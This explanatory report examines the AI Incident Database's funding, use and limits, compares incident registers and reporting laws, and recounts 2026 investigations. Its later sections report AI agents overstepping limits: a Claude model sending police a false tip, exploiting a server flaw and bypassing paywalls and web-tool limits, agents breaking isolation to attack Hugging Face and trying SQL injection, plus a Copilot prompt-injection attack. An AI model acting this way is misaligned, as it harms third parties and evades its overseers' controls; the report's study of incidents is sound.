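Trustible's chief technology officer said that the company's own lists of risks "already draw heavily on AIID data". Trustible was using the database before it became a sponsor. Anyone can use the data for free, which gives companies little reason to pay, so the Collaborative has to offer sponsors something that other users don't get.

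It offers a chance to promote their brands, "direct input into the development of the database" and "early and guaranteed access to incident data and metadata". The announcements don't list prices or define "early".

Early access is a limited concern because nearly everything in the database comes from sources that are already public, so a sponsor gets a head start only on the editors' summaries and labels. A gap of a few hours would hardly matter, but if it were several weeks, a small credit union that can't afford Trustible might hear about a new voice-cloning scam after its customers had lost money. The Collaborative could avoid the problem by publishing every record to everyone at the same time and charging for alerts, technical support and a guaranteed connection.

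The promise of "direct input" into "development" needs more explanation. Trustible (2026) states that it will have no role in editorial decisions and will not influence which incidents the database includes or how editors evaluate them. That is compatible with direct input if "development" means software features. But a sponsor might also ask for new categories that match what it sells, and categories affect what researchers count.

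Compliance firms also have an interest in a large and growing number of incidents, because they sell more when businesses are afraid of AI. But their customers use AI, and some will be listed in the database as the deployer of a system that hurt someone. A sponsor could therefore want more incidents overall but gentler descriptions of those involving its customers. The open data and published rules make it fairly easy to detect pressure to soften descriptions. A gradual loosening of the criteria would be harder to see, because the rules change anyway as technology does.

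McGregor's choice of sponsors still seems reasonable. AI developers would be much worse sponsors because they appear in the records so often. Foundations have funded the database before, but have given it little compared with the testing groups. Compliance firms need current data every month, and the database needs someone to pay for producing it. McGregor also has evidence of demand, because companies were already buying Google ads that appear when someone searches for the database's address.

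The main weakness is that the trial is too short, because an editor can't plan a career around one year of sponsorship. The database could also come to depend on a single lead sponsor as much as it would on a dominant donor. Several sponsors on two- or three-year contracts, each paying a modest share, would be safer.

### Who uses it

McGregor writes that the database reached more than 400,000 active users in 2025. That November, people and programs transferred enough data to download the whole database nearly 80,000 times. These figures show that many people find the site, but website statistics don't distinguish safety engineers from casual visitors. McGregor also wonders whether AI agents caused some of the traffic.

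The database's best-documented use is research. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) compares all 874 incidents in the database on 13 January 2025 with the concerns of software developers who build on other companies' AI models. Two researchers independently matched each incident to types of failure raised in interviews and surveys. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) studies who takes responsibility after AI causes harm. Neither team could easily have assembled hundreds of cases from scratch.

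The database has probably also influenced official definitions. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that the database's team helped lay the groundwork for the common AI incident reporting framework of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. McGregor adds that this framework led to work on incident standards at two other bodies, ETSI and ISO. This is the founder's own account, but McGregor and colleagues were already describing their work with the OECD in 2022. The OECD has also influenced the database, as Paeth and colleagues planned to align its "issues" with what the OECD calls "hazards".

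There is much less public evidence about the product managers, risk officers and engineers McGregor originally had in mind. In his 2020 paper, he imagines a risk officer at a social network that is about to launch automatic translation, to show how the database could help. The officer searches the database and finds a real case in which police arrested a man after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The network then clearly labels its translations as machine-generated.

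### Has it prevented a repeat failure?

No published study shows that the database has prevented a failure from recurring. McGregor told Mozilla that recording incidents was motivating companies to build better systems, but the profile doesn't name a company or a product change. Companies may have made such changes privately, since few would want to announce that they had nearly repeated a competitor's mistake.

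Failures do recur. Legal documents with AI-generated errors are now so common that the editors' guide has a standard title for them, and Sullivan & Cromwell filed one despite well-publicised earlier cases. This doesn't prove that the database failed, because other firms may have read about the same cases and started checking their citations, and a mistake they avoided would leave no record. A rising number of incidents doesn't prove it either, because people use AI far more than they did in 2020.

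The aviation model also fits only part of the collection. Pilots and aircraft makers want to prevent crashes, but many people who make deepfakes, such as criminals who fake videos of Elon Musk for scams, have no wish to learn from past harm. Deepfakes made up more than half of the incidents logged in 2025, by Cybernews' count. Banks, social networks and possible victims can still use those records to block attacks, but they can't control whether someone attempts one.

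Trustible could measure the database's effect by sending its alerts to a random half of its customers immediately and to the other half six months later. Comparing the number of failures directly would be difficult. If 2 percent of companies without alerts had a certain kind of failure during the test and alerts cut that to 1 percent, the study would need about 2,300 companies in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It would be much easier to count how many companies in each group added a test, changed a setting or dropped a supplier after a relevant incident. A difference there would be the first good evidence that companies act on information from the database, though it would not prove that anyone had avoided harm.

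## Other incident registers and the incentives to report

The AI Incident Database contains only what someone has already made public. Some other registers use software to search news from around the world, and others depend on laws that require companies to report incidents. Aviation has a confidential system that collects reports of mistakes from the people who made them, but AI has no comparable system on that scale.

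| Register | Where entries come from | Who pays | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | News, sorted by language models | The OECD, with support from a foundation | Anyone |
| AIAAIC | News and other public sources | Mainly volunteers, with their time | Anyone |
| MIT's AI Incident Tracker | The AI Incident Database | A university research group | Anyone |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, and the public | The state | Officials; the public gets a yearly anonymous summary |
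| EU rules for high-risk systems | Companies that supply the systems | National governments | Regulators |
| EU rules for the largest models | Developers | The European Commission | The EU's AI Office and national regulators |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Companies, in confidence | MITRE and partner companies | Participants, without identifying details |
| NASA's aviation system | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew | The American aviation regulator | Anyone, once NASA has removed the names |

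### Lists made from the news

The OECD's monitor runs almost without human editors. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it has worked like this since November 2024:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event.
2. The monitor takes the events that involve AI, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards most of the irrelevant ones. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, which did harm, and hazards, which plausibly could.
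3. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets whichever label is most common among its articles.
4. Another model writes a title and summary from three leading articles and records details such as the severity of the harm.
5. The software compares the event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor, and a model decides whether to merge them.

The OECD's monitor collects articles about an event for four days. Later articles are likely to be counted as a separate event, so a lawsuit that returns to the news every few months could inflate the count. The OECD doesn't check whether the articles are true.

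The methodology page for the OECD's monitor gives its daily output as about 10 incidents and hazards in one place and about 30 in another. Even 10 a day is six times the rate at which the AI Incident Database was adding incidents in mid-2026. Both registers draw heavily on the news, so much of the gap must come from their methods, including the OECD's decision to count hazards.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), which Charlie Pownall started in 2019, relies on people instead. It also covers controversies in which nobody has shown any harm. MIT's tracker uses a language model to label existing records from the AI Incident Database by type of risk and severity. This helps with the database's shortage of labels but doesn't find new incidents.

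### Why a count is not a rate

Registers based on press reports can't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous, which is often what people who quote them want to know. That would require a rate, such as the number of harmful events per million uses.

Suppose AI causes 1,000 harmful events one year and journalists cover 10 percent of them, so a register lists 100. The next year AI causes 800, but journalists are more interested in AI and cover 20 percent, so the register lists 160. The register's count has risen by 60 percent, although the number of harmful events has fallen by 20 percent. If people also used AI twice as much in the second year, the number of harmful events per use fell by 60 percent.

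Nobody outside the companies knows how much people use most AI products, and journalists can't cover failures that go unnoticed. The other side's lawyers will probably catch a court case that a chatbot invented, but an applicant rejected by a faulty hiring tool may never learn that software made the decision. Journalists also favour new and strange failures, so later fake legal citations get less attention than the first ones.

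Driverless cars are a partial exception. American regulators have required crash reports for automated vehicles since 2021, and some operators publish their mileage, so researchers can calculate crashes per mile.

### Estimating what both lists missed

Comparing two incomplete lists can sometimes show how much is missing. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish there are. They catch some, mark and release them, then count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

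Suppose one register lists 100 incidents and another lists 80, with 20 on both. Of the second register's 80 incidents, 20 (a quarter) are also on the first. If the second list is a fair sample of all incidents, the first must contain about a quarter of the total, which gives

100 × 80 / 20 = 400.

Together the two lists contain 160 different incidents (100 + 80 − 20), so about 240 are on neither.

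The estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. But registers that read the same newspapers break this assumption. Suppose the true total is 1,000 and only 400 incidents ever reach the press. The first register finds a quarter of those 400, or 100, and the second finds a fifth, or 80. They should share

400 × 1/4 × 1/5 = 20.

These numbers match the example, so the method again gives 400. That is the number of incidents that reached the press, and it leaves out the other 600. In general, if a share q of N incidents reaches the press, the method estimates q × N, however carefully the two registers are compiled.

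Famous incidents lower the estimate further, because both registers will probably include a fatal crash, while either could miss a small local scam. If famous cases raised the overlap from 20 to 40, the estimate would fall to 200. Poor matching raises the estimate. If researchers recognized only 10 of the 20 shared incidents, it would double to 800.

Comparing MIT's tracker with the AI Incident Database would be pointless, because every incident in the tracker comes from the database. The best comparison for a list compiled from press reports would be a list with a completely different source, such as reports that companies must file by law. Only officials with access to those reports could make the comparison, but they could publish the result without naming anyone.

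### Reporting required by law

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million.

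The law defines incidents narrowly. They include catastrophes, and deaths or injuries caused by a stolen or uncontrolled model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state will publish anonymous summaries from 2027, but the law covers so few developers that the summaries may have to be vague to avoid identifying them.

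The European Union has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for the largest general-purpose models. Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to national regulators, usually within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone may have died. The EU has postponed the main duties for these systems until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

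The AI Act has required developers of the largest models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. The Act's voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

Mandatory reporting can reveal failures that never reach the press, and governments pay the staff who read the reports. But a company can report only what it knows about. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so an incident that takes three months to discover may not be reported until three and a half months after it happened.

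### The false homicide tip

On 18 July 2026, one of Anthropic's Claude models submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. The tip went to a spam folder (Wilson, 2026, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*). The tip seems to have done little harm, but it also gave the police no reason to look for its source.

Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites a press report that the company took more than two months to discover the tip. If so, most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, and it told the police at most about 19 days after finding out.

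On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed a group of such cases. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. It also used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

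The report didn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The public could connect one case to Philadelphia because the police issued their own statement. None of the reporting laws above would clearly have required Anthropic to disclose the tip, since nobody was hurt.

Other incidents in 2026 also took weeks or months to come out.

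| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Claude model got into an outside organisation's system during a security test | January | Anthropic, in August | 9 September |
| AI agents flooded a dormant German wiki | From 24 May | A moderator, on 2 June | September |
| AI agents tried to hack a US Department of Education website | 17 June | Transluce, by 25 September | Late September |
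| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face, before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible | July |
| Claude sent the false homicide tip | 18 July | Anthropic, more than two months later | 9 October |

The January case shows that a company can miss serious incidents even when it is looking for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff came across transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, which turned up nothing else as severe. The company might have found the fourth incident much later if it hadn't been preparing files for an outsider.

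### Why companies stay silent

A company that discovers an incident has reasons not to report it. A written account can become evidence in a lawsuit, customers may leave, and a detailed report can show competitors how the company trains or monitors its models.

Honest companies can also look worse than secretive ones. If ten developers each have five incidents and only one reports them, the public sees five failures at that company and none at the other nine. Legally requiring all ten to report would remove much of this disadvantage, but only if someone could catch those that didn't.

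The German wiki incident may be an example of a company not reporting an incident it knew about. According to Willison, AI agents made about 13,000 edits there in the week after 16 June and stopped abruptly on 22 June. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers took evidence of this kind to mean that OpenAI staff had probably learned of the activity and shut the agents down. OpenAI apparently chose not to disclose the episode, which became public in September. Nobody outside the company knows exactly what its staff understood in June, so it is hard to say whether they hid the incident or thought it unimportant.

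### How aviation gets people to report

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976, while the FAA kept paying for the programme.

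A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude, for example, can send NASA an account of what happened. Analysts read it and can call the pilot with questions. NASA then returns the part of the form that identifies the pilot, which serves as proof of filing. It removes names and other identifying details from the account and adds it to a public database. If a report describes an urgent danger, such as a confusing runway sign, NASA can issue a warning without revealing who reported it.

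The FAA can't use a pilot's report to NASA to punish the pilot, except in cases of accidents and crimes. If it learns of a violation another way, it normally waives the fine or suspension as long as the pilot filed a report within ten days, the mistake was not deliberate and the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years. The FAA can still record the violation. This protection gives pilots a personal reason to report, and NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

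These reports can't be used to calculate a rate of mistakes either, because some people report more readily than others. But they describe how mistakes happen, which is often enough information to fix a confusing sign.

### Would it work for AI?

Removing names from reports hides who sent them when thousands of pilots make similar mistakes. It would work much less well for the few companies that build the most advanced AI. Anyone who read about hundreds of agents attacking Hugging Face would know that the developer was OpenAI. Hospitals, banks and law firms that use AI are much more like the pilots. One bank's report of a faulty tool could warn thousands of others without revealing which bank sent it.

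The protection would also have to be different. A pilot mainly fears losing a licence, and the FAA can promise not to take it. An AI company has more to fear from lawsuits, lost sales and competitors. A law could keep the report out of court but leave the underlying records available, so an injured person could still prove a case. Engineers at AI companies would also need protection from their employers, which NASA's system doesn't offer to pilots.

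Unlike a pilot, who can explain what led to a mistake, a user often can't explain what an AI agent did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which researchers hid instructions in an email. The instructions could make the assistant reveal a user's sensitive information without the user knowing. A useful report on such an attack would need the email and a record of the agent's actions. According to the paper, existing AI incident reports rely largely on public data, which leaves out sensitive evidence such as an agent's reasoning. A confidential register could accept that evidence if companies kept it.

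In 2024 MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the American government, started a small register where companies can report AI security incidents in confidence. Participants receive anonymised versions of the reports. This arrangement suits attacks on AI systems better than harm to the public, because companies want to know how to defend themselves and often see themselves as the victim.

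NASA's system would therefore work best for the many organisations that use AI. A neutral public body with steady government funding and no power to fine anyone could collect their reports. Serious incidents at the largest developers need something closer to an aviation crash investigation, which is a separate process run by an agency that can demand evidence.

### What METR needed to investigate OpenAI

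After the attack on Hugging Face, METR proposed that outsiders should lead or closely review investigations of serious AI incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access METR said they would need:

- the ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- complete transcripts, or the environments in which the models acted
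- interviews with staff
- automated searches of the training data for similar incidents

METR would also like deeper investigations to include experiments that remove parts of the training data to find out which parts caused the behaviour. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

OpenAI gave METR much less access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit, but invited the team back when the team's draft reports showed gaps in the data. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted to a shared board. They couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI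 had shut down and made inaccessible even to its own researchers.

They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had used the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. But OpenAI had limited the investigation to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July. The team could not examine earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the company's plans to prevent a repeat.

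METR had too much material for three people to read, so the team had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which it called "often-unreliable". This was the main reason it used about $400,000 of free credits. Even without salaries, that amount is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire audit at their lowest level.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators wrote that they had mentioned every important redaction. They admitted that, while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They stood by their conclusions. The extra visits suggest that OpenAI was willing to help.

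In Fortune (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. The article calls for a regulator that can compel companies to hand over evidence. Such a regulator would solve the problem of access but not the shortage of experts.

### What Transluce found without permission

Transluce, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, has also investigated incidents without any help from a developer. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) drew its main evidence from a Portuguese web archive and a link-scanning service, two public websites that agents had used to fetch pages.

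On 17 June, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website. At one point they tried a basic SQL injection, which adds text to a request so that a badly protected database will treat it as a command, but it failed. The requests matched a Google benchmark question about school counsellors and race-related bullying, so the agents were probably trying to answer a research question and had not been told to hack anything. More than 10,000 requests carried a tag starting with "oai", which suggests a link to OpenAI.

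Transluce told the department on 25 September, exactly 100 days after the attempt. The department said it had seen no effect on its services. The researchers found no case in this data of agents reaching private information. They did not confidently attribute similar attempts on Canada's national archives to OpenAI.

The method needs no permission, and no company can redact the result. But the researchers couldn't read the agents' reasoning, and the method works only when agents leave traces on public websites. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists five investigations from September and October 2026, three of them written by volunteers. In two, neither the model nor its operator is known.

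METR's and Transluce's methods complement each other. Public traces can reveal an incident that a company hasn't disclosed, and investigators with access to the company can then explain it.

Transluce's funding matters here because its findings often concern OpenAI. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32 percent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal wealth of Anthropic employees and 6 percent from that of OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. It took no money from the companies themselves. A critic could still object that employees of one developer help pay for investigations of its main competitor. Transluce has a good answer in this case because it published the data on the Department of Education incident, so anyone can check it.

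### The day CVE nearly stopped

Even an essential register can have fragile funding. One example is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the list of software flaws that inspired the AI Incident Database. MITRE runs the list, and the American government pays for it through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract would expire the next day. The existing list would stay online, but MITRE would add no new flaws after that, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). Without new CVE numbers, one security firm might warn about a flaw under one name while another released a fix under a different name, and a hospital might not realise that it needed the fix.

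The warning alarmed people across the industry, and CISA extended the contract that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). CISA used an option already in the $57.8 million contract, which The Record reports allowed it to continue until 16 March 2026. The agency, which was facing deep cuts at the time, would not discuss what would happen after that date.

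Members of CVE's board announced a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, to protect the programme's stability and independence, according to Tenable's *MITRE CVE Program Funding Extended For One Year* (2025). But the government continued to pay for the programme. In March 2026, CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract to remove the approaching expiry date. Its sources said CVE now appeared to have a protected line in CISA's budget.

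CVE's only funder gave it far more money than the AI Incident Database has ever announced receiving, and few foundations could replace a contract of that size. CVE was at risk because it had one funder, one contract expiry date and no reserve. A public AI register could reduce that risk with a multi-year contract, a year's notice before any cut and enough savings to operate while it looks for another funder.

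Thousands of companies also depended on CVE and complained within hours when its funding was in doubt. Few businesses yet depend on an AI incident register in the same way, so a register that lost its funding might stop adding entries.
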